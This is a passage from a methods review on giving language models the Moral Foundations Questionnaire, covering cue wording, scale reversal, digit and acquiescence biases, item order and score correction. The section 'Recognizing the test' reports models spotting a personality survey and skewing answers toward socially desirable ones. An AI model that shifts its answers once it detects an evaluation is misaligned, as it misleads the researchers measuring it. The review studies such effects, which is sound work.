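First-token scoring makes the end of the prompt especially important, because the researcher reads the probabilities immediately after it. Andersen and Dichas compared four Norwegian cues, which translate as "Answer:", "My answer is:", "Number:" and "Answer (1–6):". They ranked the five foundations by score under each cue and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

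W = 12S / (k²(n³ − n)),

where k is the number of rankings and n the number of things ranked. To get S, one adds up each foundation's ranks over the four cues, subtracts the mean of these rank totals from each total, squares the differences and adds them up. W is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if the rank totals are all equal.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, three of the four cues produced the same ranking of the foundations and the fourth swapped two neighbouring ones, which gives a Kendall's W of .963. NorMistral-7B's rankings were less stable, with a W of .762. Authority and loyalty kept their places, while care and purity each moved by about one rank. When Andersen and Dichas added a fifth prompt with no cue, W fell to .62 for Qwen and .35 for NorMistral.

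The order of the foundations thus stayed largely the same when the cue changed, but the scores shifted. Suppose a new cue adds two points to every foundation's score, so a model's care score rises from 28 to 30 and its loyalty score from 20 to 22. Care still leads loyalty by eight points, but its lead over the Norwegian average of 26.7 grows from 1.3 points to 3.3. If the cue also stretches or compresses the scores, the gap between care and loyalty changes too, and only their order stays the same.

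A researcher may say that a model ranks care above loyalty if the ranking holds under several cues. Comparing the model's care score with that of a model from another study requires the same prompt in both studies. Even then, a cue may raise the first model's scores by two points and leave the second model's unchanged. Andersen and Dichas used Kendall's W to compare foundations within one model, not across models, so their results cannot rule this out.

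The two coefficients are also weaker evidence for stable rankings than they appear. Both models failed the catch items, so the order of their foundations is not a moral ranking, even if it is stable. The test would be more informative for Gemma 4 or Qwen3-14B, which passed the catch items.

### Positions, digits and labels

Researchers use "reversal" for two operations that expose different faults. Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept each digit with its label, so the list ran from "5: strongly agree" down to "0: strongly disagree". Andersen and Dichas reversed the meanings of the digits, so 1 stood for the highest rating and 6 for the lowest, then converted each answer d back to the usual direction by calculating 7 − d. The table shows what each method reveals about three imaginary models on a scale from 1 to 6.

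| How the model answers | Original scale | List reversed, digits keep their labels | Digits swapped, answer converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the first option | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Always writes the digit 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Always means "moderately agree" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the digits and the method of Jung and colleagues both detect a model that chooses by position. Only swapping the digits detects a model that always writes 5, because Jung and colleagues' method gives such a model a perfect consistency score of 1. Their figures therefore measure sensitivity to the order of the list and may miss a preference for particular digits.

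In the same study, Gemma 3 1B also answered eight items about racism from another questionnaire. It kept every answer when the punctuation changed and none when the list of answer options was reversed, so it seems to have chosen purely by position. On the MFQ, it kept 47 per cent of its answers after the reversal, so position explains less there.

Larger models do not reliably keep more of their MFQ answers when the list of options is reversed. Llama 3.1 improves from 40 to 72 per cent between its 8B and 70B versions, but Qwen 2.5 keeps 45, 48, 59 and 47 per cent as its size increases from 7B to 72B. Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91 per cent of its answers on a questionnaire about sexism but only 48 per cent on the MFQ, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86 and 62 per cent, so the models don't have trouble with reversed lists in general. Both questionnaires have six answer options, so the number of options cannot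 explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that models firmly reject most sexist statements, which puts their answers at one end of the scale, while many MFQ items invite an intermediate rating that can easily change from a 3 to a 4. Comparing the models' answer probabilities on the two questionnaires would test this.

The choice of digits can matter even without any reversal. On the usual scale from 0 to 5, the digit 3 means "slightly agree", but on a scale from 1 to 6 it means "slightly disagree". A model that writes 3 for every item gets a foundation score of 18 with either numbering, but the 18 from the second scale converts to 12 on the usual one. The same written answers therefore produce scores that differ by six points.

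### Reversed politics and relabelled choices

A language model's stable answers can be misleading. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, in place of human participants to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology. In one of these studies, participants place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and the researchers test whether their politics predict how relevant they find loyalty, authority and purity to moral judgements. The test requires participants with different politics, but the model's answers to some studies barely varied, as if the question had a single correct answer. The 2023 preprint lists the moral foundations study among those that could not be analysed for this reason. When the researchers reversed the answer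 options, the model's stated politics reportedly flipped.

Someone who asked the question only in the original order could have repeated it a thousand times and mistaken the near-unanimous answers for a firm political identity, because repetition reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of answer order. The model is long obsolete, so this result does not show how often current models behave this way.

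Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the labels of the options also affect the answers. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who should be spared. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 per cent of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38 per cent of Mistral 7B's, 36 per cent of Llama 3 8B's and 20 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. A model choosing at random would change about half its answers, so Llama 2 was no more consistent than chance.

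Some of these changes must come from random sampling, since Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, changing the separator symbols between the parts of the prompt changed about 11 per cent of the answers, and new labels changed nearly twice as many. Mistral 7B seems to have chosen between the two scenarios mainly by their position. About 10 per cent of its answers changed when Oh and Demberg swapped the labels but not the scenarios, compared with 78 per cent when they swapped the scenarios.

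A preference for one answer label can look like a moral preference if that label usually goes with the same kind of outcome. Oh and Demberg noticed that in Takemoto's earlier study of moral dilemmas, choosing "Case 1" meant sparing the larger group about three quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to value saving more lives. Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas in which each outcome was equally likely to be Case 1 or Case 2, and some models then showed hardly any preference on several of the moral dimensions.

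These percentages come from choices between two outcomes, so they cannot be applied to MFQ ratings. The MFQ is also vulnerable to a preference for high digits. A higher rating always raises the score, so this preference raises the scores for all five foundations together. This bias distorts comparisons with people more than it distorts the order of the foundations.

Presenting the options in both orders is now common. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for example, does this with pairs of morally wrong acts. It also notes that the order of scenarios affects human moral judgments, and that it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

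### Averaging the two directions

If a researcher has a model's ratings for both directions of the scale, averaging them can remove a bias towards certain digits. Let x be the rating that the model would give on a scale from 1 to 6 if only the content mattered, and let b be the amount by which it tends to write a higher digit. On the original scale, its answer is

x + b.

When the researcher swaps the digits, the content calls for the digit 7 − x. The bias again raises the digit, so the model writes 7 − x + b. Converting this back gives

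7 − (7 − x + b) = x − b.

The average of the two ratings is ((x + b) + (x − b)) / 2 = x, and half the difference between them is b. For example, a model with x = 4.2 and b = 0.5 answers 4.7 on the original scale. On the swapped scale, 4.2 becomes 2.8, so the model answers 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.3, which converts back to 3.7. The average of 4.7 and 3.7 is 4.2. The same reasoning applies to a bias towards options near the end of the list, because a bias that raises the rating in one order lowers it when the list is reversed.

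Andersen and Dichas averaged their scores in this way. Gemma 4 scored 34.7 out of 36 for care on the original scale and averaged 33.0 over both directions, so it must have scored 31.3 on the swapped scale. If the bias is symmetric, b is 1.7 points for the foundation, or nearly 0.3 per item. The 3.4-point gap between the two directions is about four fifths of a standard deviation in the Norwegian sample.

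The direction of the scale also affected how human the models looked. Andersen and Dichas measured each profile's squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian averages, which gives less weight to deviations where people vary a lot. Swapping the scale roughly halved the distance, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Averaging each model's two profiles gave distances of 3.65 and 6.26, respectively. Andersen and Dichas say they cannot tell which direction gives a profile closer to a model's actual one, and they do not claim that the average does.

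Their caution is justified, because the cancellation depends on the bias being equally strong in both directions. If it is b₁ on the original scale and b₂ on the swapped one, the average is

((x + b₁) + (x − b₂)) / 2 = x + (b₁ − b₂) / 2.

With b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 0.2, every item is still 0.3 too high and the foundation score 1.8 too high.

The scale's upper limit can produce such an asymmetry. Suppose the content alone would produce a rating of 5.8 and the bias is 0.5. The original rating cannot rise above 6, so the bias adds only 0.2. On the swapped scale, the model writes 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, which converts to 5.3. The average of 6 and 5.3 is 5.65, which is lower than 5.8. This could affect Gemma 4's care score, since its average rating on the original scale was almost 5.8.

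Averaging the two ratings does not remove a bias toward the wording of a label. A model that favors the label "extremely relevant" will choose it whether it is numbered 6 or 1. Both ratings are then too high by some amount c, so their average is x + c. Averaging does not remove a tendency to agree with every statement either, for the same reason.

Averaging can make meaningless answers look reasonable. A model that always writes 5 scores 5 on the original scale and, after conversion, 2 on the swapped one, for an average of 3.5. Repeating any other digit gives the same average. Six such items add up to 21, close to the Norwegian averages of 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. Researchers should therefore publish the scores for both directions along with the average, and average only if the model responds to the content in both. Andersen and Dichas left out Qwen3-8B because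 it passed the catch items on the original scale but usually failed them on the swapped one.

### Agreeing or disagreeing

Some researchers replace the six options with "agree" and "disagree". Choosing between these may be easier for a model than choosing between "slightly" and "moderately", but the answer no longer shows the strength of agreement. The two options also don't suit the first half of the MFQ-30, which asks how relevant something is. To use them there, the researcher must first rewrite items such as "Whether or not someone was cruel" as statements.

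Published human averages are of little use for comparison when a model can only agree or disagree, because the same average can come from different rates of agreement. On the scale from 0 to 5, an item averages 3 if everyone answers 3 (slightly agree), but also if 60 per cent answer 5 and 40 per cent answer 0, in which case only 60 per cent agree. To compare a model's agreement rate with people's, a researcher needs either the individual human answers, which can be divided into agreement and disagreement, or a new sample of people who answer the two-option version.

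In *MoralBench*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to build human averages into the score. A model receives H, the average human rating of a statement, if it agrees with the statement, and 5 − H if it disagrees. For a statement with a human average of 2.73, agreeing earns 2.73 points and disagreeing earns 2.27.

The resulting total does not measure how strongly a model endorses a foundation. One purity item says that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural, and Ji and colleagues give it a human average of 2.15. A model that agrees gets 2.15 points for purity and one that disagrees gets 2.85, so rejecting the statement earns a higher purity score than accepting it. A model that agrees with every item, regardless of the items' content, gets a profile that exactly matches the human average.

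Ji and colleagues' scores are not comparable with ordinary MFQ scores either, because they reflect how often a model took the side that most of the human averages favoured. The five models in the study, which are now obsolete, had care totals between 9.9 and 13.2, while the average for politically moderate Americans is 20.2. Given how the totals were calculated, this gap does not mean that the models gave care only about half as much weight.

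Ji and colleagues tested models in an agree–disagree format and in a comparative format, where the model picks the more moral of two statements and earns a point if its choice has the higher average human rating. The models' ranking changed considerably between formats. Llama 2 had the highest total in the agree–disagree format, 58.5, and the lowest in the comparative format, 8.0, while GPT-3.5 moved from third place to first. Ji and colleagues suggest that models scoring high in one format and low in the other lack a deep understanding of moral principles. But a model could do this without lacking such understanding, because the agree–disagree format requires it to take a position on a single statement, while the comparative format requires it to predict which of two statements people endorse more strongly.

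A two-option format is less of a problem when the answers are not used as scores. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced the MFQ's answer scale to "agree" and "disagree" to describe a moral outlook to a model, for example by giving it answers that endorse or reject all the authority items. They then measured how this description changed the model's answers on a political test. The questionnaire is part of the instructions in this experiment, so it needs no human norms.

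### Five options and six

The MFQ-30 has six answer options, scored from 0 to 5, and the MFQ-2 has five, scored from 1 to 5. To compare scores from the two, researchers can convert an MFQ-30 rating r to 1 + 0.8r, so that 0 becomes 1 and 5 stays 5. The converted ratings have the same range as MFQ-2 ratings, but they may not mean the same thing.

One reason is that only the five-option scale has a middle option. A model with no leaning either way on six loyalty statements can answer 3 to each of them on that scale, which puts its average exactly in the middle. With six options, it has to choose between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree". If it always chooses "slightly agree", its average is 3 on the scale from 0 to 5, which converts to 3.4 on the scale from 1 to 5. The model seems more loyal on the older questionnaire only because that version has no neutral option.

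The same rating can represent different positions on different answer scales. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies first-token scoring to the MFQ-2 with the digits 1 to 5, while Andersen and Dichas use the digits 1 to 6. An average rating of 3.5 is therefore above the midpoint in the first study and exactly at the midpoint in the second.

The MFQ-30 and MFQ-2 also label their answer options differently. A model can agree on the MFQ-30 that loyalty matters and still deny on the MFQ-2 that a statement about feeling loyal describes it. No formula corrects for this difference, so a model's MFQ-2 scores have to be compared with human norms from the MFQ-2. If a researcher changes the number of options or their labels, people have to answer the changed version too, to provide norms for it.

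## Item order and questions asked together or separately

A person who takes the MFQ-30 sees all 32 items in a fixed order and can remember earlier answers while rating later ones. A researcher who tests a language model can imitate this by keeping the items in one conversation, or can start a new conversation for each item. In separate conversations, a rating depends only on the instructions and the item. In a shared conversation, everything that came before is part of the model's input. If q stands for an item and r for a rating, the tenth rating follows the distribution

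P(r₁₀ | q₁, r₁, …, q₉, r₉, q₁₀).

Several of the MFQ studies described so far asked each question in a separate conversation. Even then, the prompt can contain a digit that the model could copy. Abdulhai and colleagues included an example item with a rating in each prompt, and they varied that rating to keep it from biasing the results.

Asking each item in a separate conversation rules out order effects, but the model no longer takes the test as a person does. Someone who has just given cruelty a 5 can use that rating as a reference point for the next item, while a model that sees each item alone cannot. Researchers also can't use separate answers to measure how a model's ratings vary together within one sitting.

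### Copying and staying consistent

Language models can learn a pattern from the text in their context without further training, which Ye and colleagues describe as in-context learning. A list of earlier ratings is such a pattern. A model may repeat a digit because it has just appeared, or give a rating consistent with the views in its earlier answers.

The standard order of the MFQ-30 would turn either habit into a systematic error. The items cycle through care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, so a loyalty item follows a fairness item all six times. Suppose a model would rate each loyalty item 3 on its own, gives each fairness item a 5, and on average moves a quarter of the way towards its previous rating. Its loyalty ratings then average 3.5, and its loyalty score rises from 18 to 21. Repeating the questionnaire in the same order would reproduce the error.

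In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly earlier answers influence later ones. They gave seven models a 120-item test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models normally chose option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times. They then falsified the conversation so that C appeared as the answer to every previous item. With this change, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose C for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

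Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the two GPT models still relied partly on a personality of their own, but even these models chose C more than ten times as often as before. The experiment shows that earlier answers can override an item's content. However, a history of identical answers is an extreme case and the models are now obsolete, so the experiment does not establish how often this happens in an ordinary test.

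The experiment does not separate copying from consistency either, because a model that has apparently answered "neither" a hundred times could choose it again for either reason. The MFQ-30 has the same problem, since none of its items is reverse-scored. If a model gives a 5 to the item about pride in one's country's history, copying and consistency both favour a high rating for the next loyalty item. A researcher could tell them apart by adding an opposite statement, such as that one is rarely proud of that history, which would get another 5 if the model were copying and a 0 if it were being consistent.

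A shared conversation can also make a model look more stable than it is when each item is asked separately. Sandhan and colleagues ran the test with three arrangements of the answer options and counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share was 45 per cent with separate items and 91 per cent in a shared conversation. Across three versions of the instructions, however, the same model's agreement fell from 53 per cent with separate items to 33 per cent in a shared conversation. Consistency figures from a shared conversation are therefore not comparable with the previous section's figures for reversed options, which came from separate requests.

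### Recognizing the test

A model may also answer differently once it has seen enough items to recognize a psychological test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, examined this with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They divided it into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a new session for each batch. If the number of items made no difference, scores should have been the same for every batch size.

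GPT-4's scores moved towards answers people generally consider desirable. The table shows its averages over 30 trials on a scale from 1 to 5, with the change expressed in standard deviations of human scores.

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
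| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Copying alone cannot explain this pattern, because it would have pulled the five scores together. Instead they spread apart, with the only undesirable trait falling while the others rose. Salecha and colleagues also gave GPT-4 single items and told it that they came from a Big Five survey. This had about the same effect as showing it five items at once, although there were no earlier answers to copy or stay consistent with. Asked to identify the source of five randomly selected items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45 per cent of the time.

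All the tested models showed the shift, and it was usually larger in newer and bigger models. Going from one item per prompt to ten changed scores by 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the shift did not depend on the models having memorized the exact wording.

These results come from a personality test, and Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias is weaker for tests that are less common in training data or whose answers are less tied to a person's worth. The MFQ is well known, but its desirable answers are less obvious because people disagree about obedience and chastity, even though almost everyone approves of compassion. If the same bias affects the MFQ, showing more items at once should raise care and fairness scores most reliably and have a less predictable effect on the binding foundations. A model could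 then show a wide gap between the two groups of foundations partly because it recognized that it was taking a moral questionnaire.

### Shuffled personality tests

Salecha and colleagues compared the original item order with two kinds of random order and found that order had little effect on the size of the shift, although the number of items shown at once affected it. Sandhan and colleagues compared a random order, an order that grouped the items by trait, and one that rotated through the traits as the MFQ-30 rotates through the foundations. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when items on the same trait were grouped together. Because the study tested only three orders, it could not estimate how much a model's scores vary across all possible orders.

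Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 23 open models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with the items in 250 random orders. The models received the items one by one in a continuing conversation, at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual items on the five-point scale.

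Tosato and colleagues take this as a sign that current models may lack the basis for consistent behaviour. But a standard deviation of 0.3 is modest for such a strong conclusion. A model that answers an item with a 4 in nine orders out of ten and with a 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the ratings change together. If six items each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their sum is 0.3 × √6 ≈ 0.7 when the changes are unrelated, and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 when all six ratings rise and fall together. Asking the items in one conversation makes the second case more likely, because an unusual early answer can influence all the later ones.

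The same study compared asking the questions together in one conversation with asking each one separately, using 100 paraphrases of each item. Keeping the conversation history made answers more consistent in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters and much less consistent in the 19 smaller ones. An earlier study of two personality questionnaires, *LLMs and Personalities*, had reported only that history increased variability. The difference by size is plausible because larger models may be better at using their earlier answers as a guide, but four models from two families are weak evidence for it. Large models also gave more extreme ratings, which leaves less room for variation.

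### The MFQ in one conversation

None of the MFQ studies discussed so far shuffled the questionnaire's items within a shared conversation, so the size of the order effect on foundation scores is unknown, and figures from personality tests cannot be used to estimate it. In the closest experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues placed 50 randomly chosen book dialogues before the questionnaire and found that the foundation scores stayed relatively stable. Unlike earlier questionnaire items, however, a passage of fiction contains no ratings to copy and does not reveal that the model is taking a moral test.

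Andersen and Dichas tried to compare joint and separate presentation directly. They put all 32 items of the Norwegian MFQ-30 into one prompt, asked for a numbered list of answers, and extracted the ratings with a program. They did this with the answer scale in each direction. Most of the models could not complete the task.

| Model | Readable answers, original scale | Readable answers, reversed scale |
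|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 27 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| The two NorMistral models | Some | None |
| The three Qwen models | None | None |

The researchers were right to drop joint presentation from their analysis, because even Gemma 4's two sets of answers would have covered different items. The failure was more about the format of the replies than their moral content, since Qwen3-14B passed the catch items in both scale directions when it saw each item alone. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may have contributed if models repeated the items or wrote out their reasoning before answering.

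The models in this study were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but small models do not always fail at joint presentation. Tosato and colleagues had no invalid runs in their experiment with conversation history, although some of their models had only 1 or 2 billion parameters. They asked for one digit at a time and kept the previous exchanges in the conversation, so a model never had to produce a long list. Researchers could give the MFQ the same way.

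Whether to ask the items in a shared conversation depends on what the scores are for. Sandhan and colleagues argue that a shared conversation is more realistic, because models in use have a conversation history, and call the separate format a "Disney World" test. But few users give a model 31 questionnaire items before asking for moral advice. A shared conversation is better suited to comparisons with human averages, because people rated the items with the rest of the questionnaire in view. An item asked separately is more like the first question of a new conversation. If the two formats give different scores, a researcher has to report both or say which situation the profile describes.

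### Separating order from chance

To measure the order effect on the MFQ, a researcher needs to test many random orders, run each one several times, and keep the model version, instructions, answer scale and temperature the same throughout. With only one run per order at a temperature above 0, the researcher could not separate differences caused by the order from differences caused by random sampling of the model's answers. *Stable Personas* (2026), a study of models that play assigned characters, similarly divides the variation in questionnaire scores among the character, the model, the prompt and everything else.

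For one foundation, let σ²ₒ be the variance that comes from the order and σ²ᵣ the variance between runs of the same order. If the researcher runs each order R times and averages the scores for each order, the variance of these averages is expected to be

σ²ₒ + σ²ᵣ / R.

Suppose a model takes the 32-item questionnaire in 50 different orders, 10 times each, for a total of 50 × 10 × 32 = 16,000 answers. Its loyalty scores have a variance of 1.5 between runs of the same order, and the average scores for the 50 orders have a variance of 1.15. Because each average covers 10 runs, 1.5 / 10 = 0.15 of that variance comes from differences between runs, and the remaining 1.0 is due to order. Order therefore accounts for 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5) = 40 per cent of the variance between single runs. The standard deviation due to order is one point on the 30-point scale, so a three-point difference between two models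 would be hard to attribute to order alone.

Shuffling the MFQ-30 is complicated because its two halves use different scales, one for relevance and the other for agreement. Mixing items from both halves would make the model switch scales repeatedly, which could itself affect the answers. A safer method is to shuffle the items within each half and swap the two halves in 50% of the orders. The MFQ-2 uses one scale throughout, so a researcher can shuffle all 36 items together.

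The shared conversation may influence the answers even if the order effect is small. A model that gives more desirable answers once it has recognized the test does so in every order, so the scores may shift by the same amount each time. The random orders can still reveal this influence, because each item sometimes appears early and sometimes late. If the model rates care items higher near the end than near the beginning, the preceding items have probably raised those ratings.

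Repeating the test in new conversations cannot detect such drift. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), questionnaire scores barely differed between fresh conversations, but in four of five models they rose during a neutral nine-exchange dialogue. Drift does not always occur, since *Stable Personas* found almost no change in self-reports between the 6th and 18th turns. Both studies assigned characters to the models, and neither used the MFQ.

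The last part of the design is to ask each item in its own conversation, with the same settings. The difference between these average scores and those from the shared conversations measures the total effect of having the other items in the conversation, including any part that does not depend on their order.

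## Agreement bias, middle answers and inattentive responding

A model's ratings can stay the same under every change of wording, scale and order and still have little to do with the items' content. The model may agree with items or rate them high regardless of content, which psychologists call acquiescence, or it may give nearly the same rating to every item, which is flat answering. Both habits also occur in people, and test designers usually include some items to detect them. The MFQ-30 has only its two catch items for this.

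### Thirty items that count the same way

In the scoring grid of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, each foundation score is a plain sum of six ratings. Let t be the average rating that a model would give a foundation's items on content alone, and a the amount by which it overrates every item. Its foundation score is

6(t + a) = 6t + 6a.

With a = 1, all five scores rise by six points. A model that gives great weight to all five foundations and a model that agrees with everything can have identical scores, and no calculation on those scores can distinguish them.

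The catch items detect only extreme agreement bias. A model that answers 5 to everything correctly agrees that doing good is better than doing bad, but it also rates skill at maths as extremely relevant to right and wrong. A model that overrates every item by one point rates the maths item 1 ("not very relevant") instead of 0. That answer looks attentive, although the same bias has added 30 points to the five foundation scores combined.

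Reverse-scored items would help, because if a model agrees with both a statement and its opposite, at least one answer does not reflect the content. They are easy to write for the agreement statements but not for the relevance items, because the opposite of a relevant consideration is usually relevant too. For example, someone who thinks cruelty matters to right and wrong will probably say the same of kindness.

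On a scale from 0 to 5, a reversed item calls for the rating 5 − t. The bias raises it to 5 − t + a, which converts back to t − a. If three of a foundation's six items were reversed, its score would be

3(t + a) + 3(t − a) = 6t,

and the bias would cancel. Contreras reversed about half of the direct statements in his questionnaire for language models.

A balanced test, in which half the items are reverse-scored, can make a model that always agrees look moderate. If the model answers 5 to all six items, three count as 5 and three as 0, so it scores 15 out of 30. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for personality tests. In one reference sample, people's average trait scores lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that repeats a single option on a balanced test averages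 3, so it can pass for an average person. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting scores for the regular and reversed items separately before combining them.

### Subtracting a respondent's own average

Without reversed items, a researcher can still remove a constant bias by subtracting the average of a respondent's five foundation scores from each of them. If the bias adds 6a to every score, it also adds 6a to their average, so

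(6t + 6a) − (6t̄ + 6a) = 6(t − t̄),

where t̄ is the average of t over the five foundations. The bias has disappeared, and the result shows how much weight the respondent gives to a foundation relative to the others.

The subtraction can change the interpretation considerably. The table applies it to the scores Andersen and Dichas obtained for Gemma 4 on the original answer scale. Gemma 4's five scores average 28.1, and the Norwegian means average 23.5.

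| Foundation | Gemma 4 | Norwegian mean | Difference | Difference after subtracting own averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 26.7 | +8.0 | +3.4 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 27.0 | +7.7 | +3.1 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 21.6 | +2.6 | −2.0 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 22.0 | +0.1 | −4.5 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 20.0 | +4.7 | +0.1 |

Before the subtraction, Gemma 4's authority score is similar to that of Norwegians and its purity score is considerably higher. Afterwards, its purity score matches and its authority score is well below theirs. The subtraction doesn't show whether Gemma 4's extra 4.6 points per foundation come from a tendency to rate high or from the content of the items, so it's unclear which set of scores describes the model better.

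Subtracting a respondent's mean from each foundation score also discards the overall level of the scores. A respondent who rates everything 0 and one who rates everything 5 both end up with five zeros, as does one who has thought hard and values all five foundations equally. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so no respondent can be high on every foundation. If the five original scores are unrelated and equally variable, any two adjusted scores correlate at −.25, an artefact that a researcher could mistake for a conflict between foundations.

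Subtracting the average works only if the bias raises every item equally, and items rated near the top of the scale may not have room to rise. Suppose a model would rate care items 5.7 and loyalty items 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 6, and agreement bias adds up to 1 point to each rating. Its care ratings rise only to 6 while its loyalty ratings rise to 5, so the gap shrinks from 1.7 to 1.0, and subtracting the average doesn't restore it. This ceiling may affect Gemma 4's care and fairness ratings.

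Items with no meaningful content give a more direct estimate of the bias, because a model has no reason to agree with them. The 45 questionnaires in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues include an eight-item scale of this kind, the Gavagai. A researcher could present such items with the MFQ's answer scale and subtract their average rating from the ratings of the moral items, which would preserve differences in overall level.

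### Agreement bias on a personality test

Many personality questionnaires do contain reversed items. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used one with 50 items to measure agreement bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They converted the reversed items to the same direction as the others and calculated

agree bias = average of the regular items − average of the converted reversed items.

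When answers range from 1 to 5, a respondent guided by content should score about 0 for agreement bias, and one who always strongly agrees scores 5 − 1 = 4. The average was close to zero across 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

Sühr and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the two scores of 1.5 came from the human distribution (p < .005). GPT-4 had a stronger agreement bias than 89 per cent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The researchers coded unusable answers as 3, the middle of the scale, which shows no bias in either direction. Any unusable answers would therefore have made the models look less biased than they were.

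Because the bias raises regular items by a and lowers converted reversed items by a, the score equals 2a. A score of 1.5 means the model overrated each item by 0.75 points, and a score of 0.6 means 0.3 points. The same biases on the MFQ-30 would add 4.5 and 1.8 points to every six-item foundation score. A 4.5-point increase is about one standard deviation of the Norwegian loyalty, authority or purity scores. These are rough estimates because the answer scales differ and a model may respond differently to moral statements than to statements about its sociability.

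Sühr and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, because people may prefer a model that agrees with them. They did not compare the models before and after this training, so the explanation is untested. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 more recent models, and agreement bias alone cannot explain the main difference between them. One component, partly linked to social desirability, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in scores. Models high on this component agreed more with some items about emotional overwhelm but less with some about impulsivity and loneliness. A simple tendency to agree would have made them agree more with every kind of item.

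### A bias towards "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for agreement bias using classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause was valid. A neutral version offered two options, "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked the model whether the clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. Braun found no general tendency to agree or disagree, and concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

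Braun's counts do not clearly support this conclusion. On the questions about disagreement, he compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "Void", in the neutral version. But a "no" to the question of whether the model disagrees that a clause is valid corresponds to the first option. In the neutral version, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. A perfectly consistent model would therefore say "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed, and Braun's comparison would show a large increase over 479. Llama actually said "no" 1,390 times, less than half as often as a consistent model would.

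Directly comparing the agreement and disagreement questions avoids this problem. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers should be "yes". The table uses Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | "Yes" when asked if it agrees | "Yes" when asked if it disagrees | Share of "yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
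| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o was balanced. In Polish, GPT-4o's share was 66 per cent, so the result also depends on the language.

Braun has better evidence for a "no" bias in the plain yes-or-no questions. In English, all five models affirmed the first option less often than they had chosen it in the neutral version. But the neutral version always listed that option first, so a preference for whichever option came first would produce the same pattern. The questions also had correct answers and concerned legal texts, so they are a poor substitute for statements about loyalty or chastity.

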